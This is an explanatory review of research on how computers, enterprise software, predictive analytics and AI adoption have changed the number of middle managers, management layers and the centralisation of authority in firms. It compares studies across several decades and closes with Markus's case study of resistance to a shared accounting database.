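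Top managers have reasons besides saving money to replace middle managers with computer systems. A middle manager can withhold, delay or slant information, and a system that reports directly to the top removes that uncertainty. Middle managers who choose their own systems have a different incentive, because their pay and prestige rise with the size of their units, and a computer project brings in technical staff, equipment and expertise. Combining who controls computing with what middle managers do gives four predictions.

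| | Middle managers mostly relay information and apply rules | Middle managers mostly make judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers control computing | Large fall in their number | Small fall |
| Middle managers control computing | Small rise | Large rise |

Suppose the wholesaler's director buys the system and the regional managers do little but add up sales. The director will soon see that the system can do most of their work. If the regional managers instead set prices and choose their own computers, they are more likely to use the time they save to study local competitors, and to hire an analyst each to help.

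Pinsonneault and Kraemer had devised this scheme to explain results they already knew, so it needed to be tested on other cases. They started with a company they called Energy Inc., a gas distributor with more than 1,400 employees, seven ranks, over 500 microcomputers and a highly centralised management. They chose it because a fall in the number of middle managers should be easiest to see there, and they found one. But the government had deregulated the gas industry in 1986, new competitors had entered, and profits had fallen until 1990, so the company had a motive to cut managers even without computers.

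Their larger test, *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), surveyed 155 American city governments. It related the use of information technology to the size of the middle-management workforce, and measured how centralised each city's decisions were, both in general and about computing. More technology went with fewer middle managers in cities with centralised authority, and with more of them in decentralised cities. All three studies of government bodies in the 1993 review had found growth in middle management, so finding both results among city governments is good evidence that authority matters and that being in the public sector does not explain the growth.

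A survey can't show the order of events, though. A mayor who wanted fewer managers might have centralised decisions and bought computers as parts of the same plan. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with any forecast that technology alone will determine how many managers remain. Leavitt and Whisler had described what happens in centralised organisations and assumed that the rest would become centralised too.

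### Flatter firms, with or without computers

Large American companies eventually got flatter. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's "The Flattening Firm" (2006) followed about 300 of them from 1986 to 1999, using a consulting firm's records of senior posts, reporting lines and pay. The companies were 85 years old on average, with 47,500 employees, and three-quarters of them were in the Fortune 500, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*. The number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter.

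This appears to match Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, including its timing, but the records cover only the top of each company. A firm could remove a rank between the chief executive and the division heads while keeping every regional manager below them. Part of the pay data also fits the forecast. Lower-level managers in the flatter firms earned less than their counterparts in taller ones, and higher-level managers earned more, much as Leavitt and Whisler had predicted.

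Rajan and Wulf did not consider it established that computing had made firms flatter. Their records covered managers' posts and pay but not their use of computers, and stronger competition and more demanding shareholders could also have made firms flatter. The growth in chief executives' direct reports is also ambiguous. In later work with Maria Guadalupe and Hongyi Li on the same kind of data, Wulf found that most of this growth came from heads of functions. Firms that invested in computing added heads of administrative functions such as finance, law and human resources. Their chief executives had more direct reports because head office had gained managers.

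Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) tested the effect of competition on management layers. The free trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989 and cut tariffs far more in some industries than in others, for reasons unrelated to how any one company was organised. Firms in industries that lost more protection removed more positions between the chief executive and the division heads, and more managers came to report to the chief executive. A firm that suddenly faces Canadian rivals needs to react faster and cut costs, and removing a rank may do both. This is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the studies of computing, because firms chose when to buy computers but not when their tariffs would fall.

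Communication technology seems to have had the opposite effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) reports that Guadalupe and Wulf also found more management levels in firms that invested more in communication technology, but no difference in the number of people reporting to the chief executive. Garicano's model of the knowledge hierarchy allows for this, because keeping experts higher up to answer questions is more worthwhile when questions are easier to ask. The best-documented flattening of the database era was therefore partly due to trade, and at least one kind of computing was associated with more management levels.

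### AI adoption and the number of layers

Studies of AI and hierarchy disagree in much the same way. Ewens and Giroud, who found flatter hierarchies in American public companies, worked out the layers from online résumés. If people in a firm often move from one job to another and seldom back, their algorithm ranks the second job higher. If people move in both directions, it tends to put the two jobs in the same layer. Using data on 1,491 companies, they compared each firm with itself over time and measured AI adoption by the share of its job adverts that listed AI skills.

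The estimated effect is modest. By the broadest measure, a firm that raised its share of AI adverts by five percentage points would have about 3% fewer layers, or about a third of a layer in a firm with eleven layers. For comparison, pharmaceutical companies increased their layers by roughly 2.5 to 4% after the Covid pandemic raised demand for their products.

The estimate is also uncertain. The results are statistically significant only at the 10% level, which means that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. Economists usually prefer one in twenty. Ewens and Giroud call the tests "under-powered" because a firm's number of layers barely changes from year to year, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. Their four measures of AI adoption give the same answer, but all use the same kind of job advert, so their agreement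 adds less confidence than four independent tests would. A revised version of the study, with far more résumés, finds an effect in the same direction but puts the average number of layers at six, compared with ten in the October 2025 version.

These layers also differ somewhat from the ranks on an organisation chart. At the investment bank Jefferies, an associate is one promotion above an analyst. The algorithm put most associates in the eighth layer when it ran on the whole firm, because so many jobs outside banking came in between, but in the third when it ran on the bankers alone. If AI changes who gets promoted into which job, this measure could show a flatter firm even if no managers had left.

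Tania Babina and colleagues, who devised the measure of AI adoption, looked at the mix of employees instead. According to Ewens and Giroud, Babina's team found that firms with more AI adverts tend to have a larger share of staff in junior posts and a smaller share in senior ones. This is consistent with a flatter hierarchy, but a firm could also change its mix this way by hiring more juniors, without removing any rank.

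Pieri and colleagues found the reverse in Italy. They used a compulsory survey of companies of all sizes to compare firms that had invested in "emerging information technologies" with similar firms that had not, over the periods 2014–2017 and 2017–2021. The investing firms added about 0.034 more layers than the others, or roughly one extra layer for every thirty firms, usually of managers or middle managers. The average span of control narrowed by about a quarter of a person per supervisor, but that estimate is not statistically significant under their preferred method. Later investments did not predict earlier changes in structure, which makes it less likely that the investing firms were already adding layers before they invested.

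By contrast, firms that invested in robots without the information technologies lost about 0.09 layers compared with firms that bought neither, mostly from the layer of managers just below the owner. Pieri and colleagues suggest that robots make fewer mistakes and so create fewer exceptions for those managers to handle, and they connect this with Simon's idea that management might become automated. In firms that bought both technologies, the effects on layers roughly cancelled out.

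Liudmila Alekseeva and colleagues found in American job adverts that firms seeking more AI skills also advertised more managerial posts. Adverts record hiring rather than the total number of managers, so this does not necessarily contradict the forecast of fewer managers. For example, a firm that loses twenty managers and replaces fifteen of them would post fifteen adverts but end up with five fewer managers.

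Gulati and colleagues studied software such as Jira and Smartsheet rather than AI, so their results are as relevant to databases as to AI. These programs keep a shared record of who is doing each task and how far they have got, so colleagues can coordinate without asking their manager. Among 3,017 American public companies between 2010 and 2019, those that adopted such tools reduced managers' share of employees by 3.2%, for example from 10 managers per 100 employees to about 9.7. The measure leaves out first-line supervisors, which is a limitation because they are often the people who check progress on daily tasks.

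Gulati and colleagues also draw a distinction much like the one between communication and acquisition costs. A monitoring system that alerts the branch manager to every late delivery lets each manager supervise more people, while a shared schedule that lets drivers swap deliveries among themselves reduces their need for supervision. These two effects cannot be separated in studies that count managers and group both systems under "digital technology".

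### Why the results differ

The measures alone could account for some of the disagreement. The wholesaler has three regional managers, nine branch managers and 54 front-line staff. Suppose it puts the regional managers in charge of three new branches and spreads the staff evenly across all the branches.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Management layers | 2 | 1 |
| Managers, including the director | 13 of 67 people | 13 of 67 people |
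| People reporting to the director | 3 | 12 |
| Staff per branch manager | 6 | 4.5 |

A researcher who counted management layers would find that the firm had become much flatter. One who calculated managers' share of employees would find no change, and one who asked branch managers how many people they supervised would find that the number had fallen. All three would be right because they measured different things, and the AI studies differ in the same way.

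| Study | Technology | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewens and Giroud | AI, from skills in job adverts | Layers, from moves between jobs | Fewer |
| Babina and colleagues | AI, from skills in job adverts | Junior and senior shares of staff | More junior |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | AI, from skills in job adverts | Managerial vacancies | More |
| Pieri and colleagues | Connected devices, virtual reality, big data, cloud computing, information security | Up to four layers, from occupations | More |
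| Gulati and colleagues | Collaborative work software | Managers' share of employees | Smaller |

The findings on junior staff and on vacancies can both be true if the firms were growing. For example, if a firm with 80 juniors and 20 managers hires another 40 juniors and 5 managers, it has advertised five managerial jobs, yet managers have gone from 20% of its staff to about 17%.

The firms also started with different numbers of layers. Pieri and colleagues count workers, middle managers, managers and the owner, so no company can have more than four layers, and the average in their sample is about two and a half. Many had no middle managers. When such a firm moves its records to the cloud, it may need its first manager between the owner and the workers, perhaps because somebody has to learn the system and deal with its faults. An American corporation with ten ranks has more to remove. The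 Italian method could not detect the loss of one rank of middle managers out of three, because it would count all three as one layer.

Both sources are also imprecise about which firms use AI. In the Italian survey, a company counts as an investor even if it only upgraded its information security or bought a virtual-reality headset for training. The survey answers don't show how much a firm spent or whether it used AI. The American adverts do identify AI, but only at firms that hire people to build or run it. A company whose managers only subscribe to an AI service would look like one without AI.

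Competition also complicates the AI evidence, as it did the evidence from the 1990s. In the revised version of their paper, Ewens and Giroud report that companies facing greater threats in their product markets have flatter hierarchies. A company under threat may well buy AI and remove a management layer in the same year, both to cut costs. Comparing a firm with itself over time controls for permanent differences between firms, but not for the arrival of a new competitor. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the 1989 tariff cuts, an outside event that pushed some firms to adopt AI without affecting similar firms.

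The studies that count layers or managers disagree about whether the number rose or fell, but all of them found changes too small to amount to the disappearance of middle management. The American and Italian studies found a change of a fraction of a layer, and the study of collaborative software found a change of a few managers per thousand employees.

### Announced cuts

Company announcements describe more dramatic changes. Fortune (2025) described a "Great Flattening", with Amazon cutting middle managers to create a leaner structure ready for AI. It also described a healthcare company where three people overseeing AI agents had replaced a team of ten software engineers. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year.

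That figure is the share of employees who report that their employer has removed management layers. It does not measure an effect of AI, because a survey of this kind has no comparison group of firms that did not use AI. One large employer that removes a layer can also account for many of the answers. Employees may know that a manager's post has gone without knowing why, or whether the company has created a similar post elsewhere.

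The reasons given for the same cut can vary. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15%, citing too many meetings and slow decisions. A year later the press was presenting Amazon's thinner management as preparation for AI. Both accounts may be true, but a company also has an interest in telling investors that it is cutting jobs because it is advanced rather than because it hired too many people.

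Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total, and Drucker's forecast that over 60% would go in the next decade. They also list British job cuts that a 1991 article attributed mainly to information technology, including 11,000 at NatWest and 6,000 at Lloyds. Britain was in recession at the time. Pinsonneault and Kraemer point out that firms were also cutting costs and reorganising in response to foreign competition and regulation, changes that computers could make easier without causing them.

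AI can lead a company to cut managers without doing any of their work. A company that spends heavily on computing may remove managers to pay for it, and the people who remain then have to answer the questions and settle the disputes themselves. Removing layers also has drawbacks that a headcount doesn't show. In Ewens and Giroud's data, firms with more layers promote more people from within, keep their staff longer and earn higher profits for their size and industry. These are correlations, and in the revised version of the paper flatter firms coped better with the Covid shock, so they don't prove that firms with more layers are better. But they suggest that managers in some of the layers now being removed did more than pass on figures.

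The available data end before the cuts that companies announced in 2025 and 2026. The résumés in the October 2025 version of Ewens and Giroud's study run from 2016 to 2023, the Italian data stop in 2021, and the data on collaborative software stop in 2019. They therefore describe firms that hired machine-learning specialists or bought data systems, and hardly any that gave work to AI agents. Ewens and Giroud plan to release their data on individual firms. With résumés from later years, researchers could check whether the companies that announced cuts actually lost management layers, and whether similar companies that used little AI lost just as many.

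## Who gets to decide: centralisation and delegation

A firm that removes a management layer can pass that layer's decisions up or down, so researchers had to study shifts in authority separately from changes in the organisation chart. By 1970 they disagreed about how computers affected authority. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, list Whisler among several writers who believed that computers centralised firms. Whisler said that whenever he looked at a company that had installed computers he saw a change, and "it's always in the direction of centralization". Others expected decentralisation, partly because people need room to innovate. John Dearden thought top managers would delegate about as much as before, and John Diebold thought the effect would vary with the situation.

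### Insurance companies and employment agencies

Whisler's 1970 study of insurance companies reported that decisions had moved upwards, relying on what people in the companies told him about the effects of their computers. A year later Peter Blau and Richard Schoenherr published *The Structure of Organizations*, a study of American state employment agencies, the kind of agency in which Klatzky had found her "cascade". They compared agencies with one another and found that those with computers left more decisions to local office managers. Their explanation was that automated procedures give head office an impersonal check on the work, which makes it less risky to let local managers decide.

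Both findings could be right, because the two kinds of organisation had different reasons for delegating. Zannetos and Sertel made this point about the earlier research on insurers. An insurance company sells standard policies, repeats the same procedures thousands of times, can usually wait a few days for a decision and discourages its branches from departing from the rules. Any decisions it left to branches were left there mostly because head office could not process so much paper. Once computers could do that processing, the companies centralised as they had always wanted to. In other firms, head office delegates because it does not know what works locally, and somebody there has to find out by trial and error. Faster processing at head office doesn't supply that knowledge, and a computer in the branch may make the experiments easier.

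Daniel Robey re-examined the published findings in 1977 and similarly argued that computers tend to reinforce whatever structure suits an organisation's surroundings, which means central control where conditions are stable and delegation where they keep changing. His later case studies, published in 1981, also found computers compatible with more than one structure. In 1991 Joey George and John King reviewed the debate and sorted it into four positions: computers centralise, computers decentralise, computers have no effect of their own, and the existing distribution of authority shapes how an organisation uses its computers. They thought the debate needed to consider managers' aims and organisational politics. Pinsonneault and Kraemer similarly found that the effect on middle managers depended on who controlled the computers.

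### What a count of approvals leaves out

Researchers disagreed partly because of how they measured centralisation. Most followed Herbert Simon in calling an organisation centralised if people at a high level make its decisions. Head office can gain control even as fewer decisions need its approval, so counting those decisions, the obvious way to apply Simon's definition, can be misleading.

Counting the applications a director signs can mislead us about how much has been delegated. Suppose the director of the plumbing wholesaler used to sign 40 large credit applications a month and now signs 10, because the director has had the shared system programmed to refuse credit to anyone more than 60 days behind with payments. The system blocks the other 30 before a branch manager can argue for them. One decision by the director has replaced 30 a month, and the branches have less say than before.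 The count can also rise when nobody has changed the rules, for example if boiler prices go up and more orders cross the £25,000 threshold.

Zannetos and Sertel described the general problem with measuring centralisation by the level at which decisions are made. People lower down have to work within the decisions made at the top, so each one leaves them less room for judgement, even if they go on making the same decisions as before. The decisions made at each level also change. If a computer lets plants choose their own machinery, top managers will take up larger questions they had no time for, and a count of decisions at head office may show no difference. Defining centralisation by level also produces a paradox, because top management usually makes the decision to decentralise, and that decision would count as evidence of centralisation.

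Zannetos and Sertel preferred to ask how much judgement a unit has left in pursuing its objectives. By that test, a division that only has to make a profit is highly decentralised, whatever forms it sends to head office. This is a better question than how many signatures head office collects, but the answer is much harder to quantify, and they acknowledged that they had not yet tried it on real organisations.

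Whisler had tried a different measure in 1967, the share of managers' pay that goes to the top few per cent. A rising share was supposed to indicate centralisation. But delegation can also raise the top group's share, as when the wholesaler's director gives the regional managers more authority and raises their pay to match. Whisler was puzzled when his measure showed a division becoming more centralised in a company whose policy was to decentralise. Zannetos and Sertel suggested that the measure might have been right in this case. The heads of the division could have gained authority from head office and also taken some from their subordinates, so that the company decentralised while the division centralised.

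Writers also confused the location of the computers with the location of authority. As late as 1980, Fick complained in *Small Computers in Organizations* that "decentralised" data processing could refer to hardware, to regional databases or to power and influence. Zannetos and Sertel pointed out that having one central library does not centralise a university's research. The staff who run a central computer could exploit their position, just as the staff of the power plant could.

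### ERP against data networks

Bloom and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking about particular decisions and separating the technologies. In the summer of 2006, their interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees, and 45% of the firms they approached took part. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The main analysis covers 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The median plant had 153 employees.

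The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from head office. They also asked where the firm effectively made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. Scores ranged from one (head office decided everything) to five (the plant manager had complete power). Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. Two more questions asked how much control workers had over the pace of work and the allocation of tasks, and another asked how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

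The study's technology data came from Harte-Hanks, a company that sells such records to computer suppliers and would lose customers if they were unreliable. The study treated ERP as technology that makes information easier for managers to get, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM) as technology that does the same for production workers. It treated the data lines between a firm's sites as technology that makes communication easier. ERP is the doubtful case, because top managers might also use a shared system to send orders down. However, a separate survey of IT managers in Germany and Poland supports the classification. On a scale from one to five, they gave an average score of 3.8 to the statement that ERP provided top managers with more and better information, but 2.8 to the statement that it sped up communication from the top to employees.

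| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher by 0.19 of a standard deviation | Not part of the main test | Not part of the main test |
| CAD/CAM | Not part of the main test | 10 percentage points more likely to control both pace and tasks | About 28% more |
| Data network | Lower by 0.19 of a standard deviation | 4 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant | No clear difference |

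These figures compare firms that have the technology with similar firms that do not, allowing for country, industry, size, the education of the workforce and the number of computers per employee. A difference of 0.19 of a standard deviation would move a plant manager from the median to about the 58th percentile. Bloom and colleagues also estimated that raising the use of ERP by 60%, roughly the gap in computing between Europe and America at the time, would increase plant managers' autonomy by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, as much as a 38% increase in the share of graduates would. They regard this effect as substantial, but it is small in absolute terms, since it would move the median plant manager up by less than two percentiles.

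The CAD/CAM results look larger, but they depend on very few firms. Only about 3% of the sample used the software, which would be about 18 of the 614 firms in the test of workers' autonomy. Workers controlled both their pace and their tasks in only about 8% of firms.

The study's most persuasive finding is that ERP was associated with more autonomy for plant managers, and data networks with less. Both should have centralised decisions if computers mainly gave head office better information about its plants, or decentralised them if computers mainly helped plants coordinate without going through head office. The knowledge hierarchy predicts the split. A hidden cause that would produce it is also hard to think of, because firms with ERP were somewhat more likely to have a data network as well. Whatever made firms buy ERP and trust their plant managers more would have to make firms with networks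 trust them less. The number of computers per employee had no clear relationship with autonomy, so a study that measured only hardware would have missed this difference.

### Distance from Walldorf

Comparing firms at one point in time still can't establish that the software changed who decided, because capable plant managers may both win more authority and press for better systems. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that affected the choice of technology but had no other way of affecting authority.

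For ERP they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP was founded. Firms near the inventor of a technology tend to adopt it sooner, and distance from Walldorf should not otherwise affect a plant manager's freedom to hire. For data networks they used the price of leased lines, which varied between countries because governments regulated telephone companies differently. High prices should discourage network use most in the industries that rely on networks, so they compared those industries with others in the same country.

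Both results kept their direction but became implausibly large. ERP now raised plant managers' autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the earlier estimate, and networks reduced it by 2.8, about fifteen times. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison may have understated ERP's effect because the ERP records may contain errors and because decentralised firms may find it harder to agree on a common system. But an instrument that only weakly predicts who adopts a technology can also produce extreme estimates. By a common rule of thumb, the statistic that measures an instrument's strength should be at least 10, and their figures imply about 5 for distance and about 3 for line prices.

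The ERP estimate also comes from only 161 firms, because distance from Walldorf means little for multinationals or firms across the sea. Other checks are more encouraging. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software well but not that of its competitors' products, as it should if being near SAP mattered. It did not predict whether a firm had a data network, many computers, skilled staff or a large workforce. These checks make it more believable that ERP moves decisions to plant managers, but not that the effect is close to 1.9 standard deviations. The evidence on networks is weaker, and there was no instrument for CAD/CAM.

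### Forecasts for head office

Greater use of predictive analytics was associated with more centralised decision-making. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) used confidential US Census data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. Where plants used predictive analytics more, local managers had fewer decision rights, head office had more control over data gathering, and the plant spent less on managers' pay.

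*Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, the Kenan Institute's summary of the research, lists the decisions as hiring, promotion, pay, advertising, prices, new products and capital spending. A head office that can forecast demand can set prices and choose products without asking the people who know the local market. If it can forecast staffing needs, it can take over hiring too. Eva Labro describes the data as a substitute for the plant manager's "private informational advantage". This is Jensen and Meckling's argument applied to knowledge that moves up to head office.

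As plant managers lost authority, targets became more accurate, and firms tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to them. Labro and colleagues had expected performance pay to weaken, since there is less point in rewarding people for results they no longer control.

Head office may have bought the analytics because it already wanted more control. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), an earlier version of the research, reports that head office chose which data to gather, which makes this a serious possibility. The researchers therefore also looked at increases in the government's demand for data. A plant that has to record more for the government has more data to use in forecasts, whatever its head office wants. The results still held. This strengthens the case that analytics helped to cause the centralisation, although new reporting duties could centralise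 a firm by themselves if head office takes charge of complying with them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies asked how much of the decision on hiring, new products, marketing and investment belonged to the plant, so different questions are unlikely to explain the difference in their results. The samples differ a good deal. Bloom and colleagues compared medium-sized firms in eight countries and measured their technology between 2000 and 2006, whereas Labro and colleagues had a far larger sample from a single country and could observe a change over five years. American head offices may also have become keener on central control after the financial crisis, but that would not explain why plants that used more analytics centralised more than others.

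The IT managers in the German and Polish survey thought that ERP gave better information to both top and middle managers, which doesn't fit a simple split where ERP informs the plant and analytics informs head office. If both ranks can read the same records, it matters more which of them lacked information before. Head office may see the plant's figures and still not know what to do about a broken press or a late supplier.

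A forecast differs from a database record because it supplies part of the judgement as well as the facts. Bloom and colleagues give the example of an exhaust factory whose filter supplier has a fire. With ERP, the plant manager can see the remaining stock, the half-finished work and the outstanding orders, and then decide which customers to serve first. A predictive system could estimate the cost of each delay and rank the customers. Once the ranking exists, head office can use it as easily as the plant manager can, without needing someone who knows the factory to interpret the figures.

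A forecast can also become a target. If ERP records that the plant made 900 exhausts, a forecast that it should have made 1,000 gives head office a standard for judging the manager. Labro and colleagues found closer links between targets and careers, which fits this explanation well but does not prove it, because the same plants also changed who gathered the data and who made the decisions.

Both results could fit the knowledge hierarchy theory if predictive analytics counts as a technology that makes it easier to send a plant's knowledge to head office. But almost any result would fit if researchers classified each technology after seeing what it did. The survey of IT managers gave Bloom and colleagues an independent reason for classing ERP as they did. Extending the theory to analytics or AI requires similar evidence, such as records of who opens the output and what they do next.

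### Personnel analytics in Switzerland

Not every kind of analytics is associated with centralisation. Personnel analytics uses data about employees to guide decisions about them, for instance by checking whether people who work a lot of overtime are more likely to resign. In *HR analytics*, Lehmann (2026) found that Swiss organisations that used it made both strategic and day-to-day decisions in a more decentralised way than similar organisations that did not use it.

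Lehmann's poster *HR-Analytics* (2026) uses data from a survey of just under 500 firms. Strategic decisions tended to move from the top to middle managers, and employees with no management duties made more of the day-to-day decisions. The main changes were in work scheduling, the definition of tasks, and investment. Lehmann compared two groups of firms, giving more weight to firms that resembled those in the other group, and used regression to allow for technology, industry, size, strategy and culture. Combining the two methods guards against a mistake in one of them, but not against a difference that the survey failed to measure. For example, a firm that trusts its employees may use personnel data to support them and also let them plan their own shifts.

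Lehmann attributes the contrast with Labro and colleagues' findings to the type of technology. Personnel analytics can encourage delegation by giving local managers information they did not have, or by reassuring head office that employees are acting in the firm's interest. It can also discourage delegation, by giving head office the local manager's information or by automating the decision. The term covers tools ranging from a simple chart of absences to software that allocates shifts by itself, so the Swiss average may combine firms that became more centralised with firms that became less so. Lehmann advises managers who want to strengthen their employees' role to share the data with them quickly and to use tools that support decisions without fully automating them. The advice is sensible if the theory is right, but the survey did not compare firms that shared their data with firms that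 kept it at head office.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 article "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" offers a way to analyse these cases. In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project, and both the superior and a subordinate can spend effort finding out which project is best. If the superior finds out, the superior's choice goes ahead. If only the subordinate finds out and the two have similar enough interests, the superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

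Let *E* be the chance that head office learns the best choice and *e* the chance that the plant manager does. The manager's proposal carries the day in a share

(1 − *E*)*e*

of cases. The manager also has less reason to investigate when head office is likely to overrule the result. As an illustration, suppose that *e* = 0.9(1 − *E*), and that better data raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.7.

| | Before | After |
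|---|---|---|
| Head office learns the best choice | 20% | 70% |
| The plant manager learns the best choice | 72% | 27% |
| The plant manager's proposal prevails | 57.6% | 8.1% |
| Somebody who knows the best choice decides | 77.6% | 78.1% |

The plant manager has lost nearly all real authority, although the written rules have not changed. With these figures, the number of informed decisions the firm makes barely rises, because the manager has stopped looking for answers that head office will probably ignore. Head office might do better if it gave up the right to intervene or were too busy to use it. A director with many direct reports, for example, has little time to intervene and so can credibly promise to leave them alone.

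The case is harder when the plant manager keeps the formal right to decide. Suppose a boiler factory lets its manager set the weekly output. Head office sends a forecast of 1,000 boilers and pays the manager a £10,000 bonus if output comes within 5% of it. The manager learns that a housebuilder is about to cancel an order and thinks 800 would be enough. Storing the other 200 will cost the company £20,000, but the manager makes 1,000 because the bonus far exceeds the £400 they will lose through a small profit share.

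In a survey, this manager could truthfully answer that the plant sets its own output and that nobody at head office has approved anything, even though the forecast has determined the outcome. Bloom and colleagues tried to identify real authority by asking where decisions were "effectively" made, but a manager used to following the forecast may still think of the decision as their own. The researchers also checked whether the share of plant managers' pay that came from bonuses could explain their results, and it made almost no difference. However, the bonus share doesn't show whether the target came from a forecast or from an agreement with the manager. Fick had seen this possibility in 1980, when he wrote that top managers could loosen their control over how people did things while keeping control over what they did.

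The case goes somewhat beyond Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the superior gains real authority by knowing more. Here head office doesn't need to know anything about the housebuilder, because the bonus makes the manager ignore the housebuilder too. If the company used the same forecast only as information and paid the manager for profit after storage costs, the manager would make 800 boilers. The company could also let the manager ask for a lower target, but this works only if somebody at head office has time to listen and some reason to believe what the manager says about the cancellation.

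The company still has good reason to use the forecast. If it is right 49 weeks out of 50, a manager who keeps overruling it will probably do more harm than good. In the 2019 version of their research, Labro and colleagues found that plants with more predictive analytics held less stock and shipped more goods. But a plant manager who gains nothing by correcting the forecast has little reason to look for the week when it is wrong.

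### AI that answers and AI that scores

The same distinction suggests that the same AI model could move authority down or up, depending on how it is used. A tool that answers questions from front-line staff makes information easier for them to get, and should let them settle more cases themselves. A tool that scores their decisions for head office makes it easier for managers there to overrule or penalise them, and should move real authority upwards.

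The wholesaler could use a credit model to delegate decisions or to centralise them. If a branch manager asks it about a builder, gets an estimate with reasons and is paid on profit after bad debts, the branch can handle applications it used to send to the director. If the model instead sends the director a weekly list of branch managers who gave more credit than it advised, they will soon learn to follow its advice, even though their £5,000 limit may stay the same. A firm could move from the first arrangement to the second without changing the software, by letting the director read the log of what each branch asked and what it did with the answer.

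Lehmann's results offer only indirect support, because the study does not separate AI that answers from AI that scores. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) proposes a sequence in which firms first use AI for routine tasks within their existing structure, then pool their data and centralise decisions. After that, some firms stay centralised, while others train their staff to use AI and return decisions to them. A firm may also switch between the two later.

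If so, Labro and colleagues may have observed the middle of a process that some firms will reverse. But the framework is a set of propositions drawn from earlier theories, and it allows so many paths that few results could contradict it. Its most testable claim is that employees' autonomy falls before it recovers. Researchers cannot test this with a single survey, because firms that have used AI for five years may differ in many other ways from firms that have just started.

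A company with many branches could run a better test. It could give every branch the same AI tool but let head office see the tool's recommendations and the managers' responses for only half the branches, chosen at random. Researchers would then compare how often managers in the two groups departed from the tool's advice, particularly when later events proved them right. They would need to follow the branches for several years, because managers who felt free to disagree at first might stop once head office had dismissed someone for a bad decision that the tool had advised against.

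## Who controls the shared data

At the plumbing wholesaler, a branch manager who keeps the branch's own credit records can decide when and how the director hears about a late payer. Suppose a builder owes £12,000 and has promised to pay on 4 April. The manager can leave the debt out of the March summary, or include it with a note about the promised payment. With a shared database, the director may see the debt on 31 March, without the note. The manager knows as much as before but no longer controls when and how the director finds out.

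In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (1980), the management researcher Lynne Markus argues that controlling who sees information, or defining what the organisation records, probably gives people more power than merely having access to information. She defines power as the ability to get your way when others object. On this view, a department will tend to resist a database that takes away control of its records, even if the department receives more data in return. It will resist harder if control passes to a department of equal rank than if it passes to superiors, because people generally accept that their superiors may inspect their work. Markus applied these ideas to two American manufacturers in the 1970s.

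### The accountants of Golden Triangle

Golden Triangle Corporation (a pseudonym) made chemicals and energy products and had sales of more than $3 billion. Its divisional accountants reported to the general managers of their divisions, and the accountants at head office could offer them only "broad policy guidelines". Each division recorded its transactions as it liked and sent head office a summary in a standard format. While preparing the summary, the divisional accountants could deal with anything unusual before head office, or even their own general manager, saw the figures.

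The Financial Information System (FIS), which started in the largest division in January 1975, ended this arrangement. Divisional accountants now had to enter every transaction with a 24-digit code for its type and place of origin, and the system produced the summaries. The transactions went into a single database that the corporate accountants controlled. If a division's profit looked odd, the corporate accountants could examine the entries behind it without asking anyone.

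The company's corporate accounting department created a single database, although the software it bought did not require one. Howard, who headed the department, received all his figures on the chemical divisions through their controller, Spade, with whom he was on bad terms. Corporate accountants suspected the divisions of lying to them, and one divisional accountant conceded that there might have been "some withholding of data". In 1972 Howard's department bought an accounting package that would have left each division with its own database. It then spent over two and a half years modifying the package, replacing the divisional databases with one corporate database. The design team had no members from the divisions.

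All the major divisions were using FIS by the end of 1975. Joining was supposedly voluntary, but any division that waited had to supply the same information by hand. One division also kept its old ledgers for two years, until somebody took them away. This doubled its recording work, and it blamed FIS whenever the two sets of books disagreed. An accountant in the first division wrote angry memos in 1975 and 1977, and the company set up a task force after each. When the second task force's work ended in March 1978, it was discussing whether to scrap the system.

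The divisions grudgingly accepted FIS for the company's official accounts, but they kept resisting the corporate accountants' wish to use it to show the profit on each product. One divisional accountant explained that this would mean entering every transaction under one of a thousand commodity codes, when the division already had a program that did the job with no extra work.

### People, system or power

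Markus's 1983 article on the case, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares three explanations for why people resist a system. The first is their own characteristics, such as a dislike of change. The second is that the system is badly designed. The third is how the system's design interacts with the organisation, in this case by moving power from one group of accountants to another. LibreTexts' *Positivist Case Research Exemplar* sets out the evidence on each.

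| Explanation | Resistance should fall if the company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Moves the resisters and brings in others | The company rotated accountants between posts, and resistance continued or grew |
| The system | Fixes the technical faults | The company fixed most of them, and the divisions were still resisting a year later |
| The interaction | Corrects the imbalance of power | The company did not try this |

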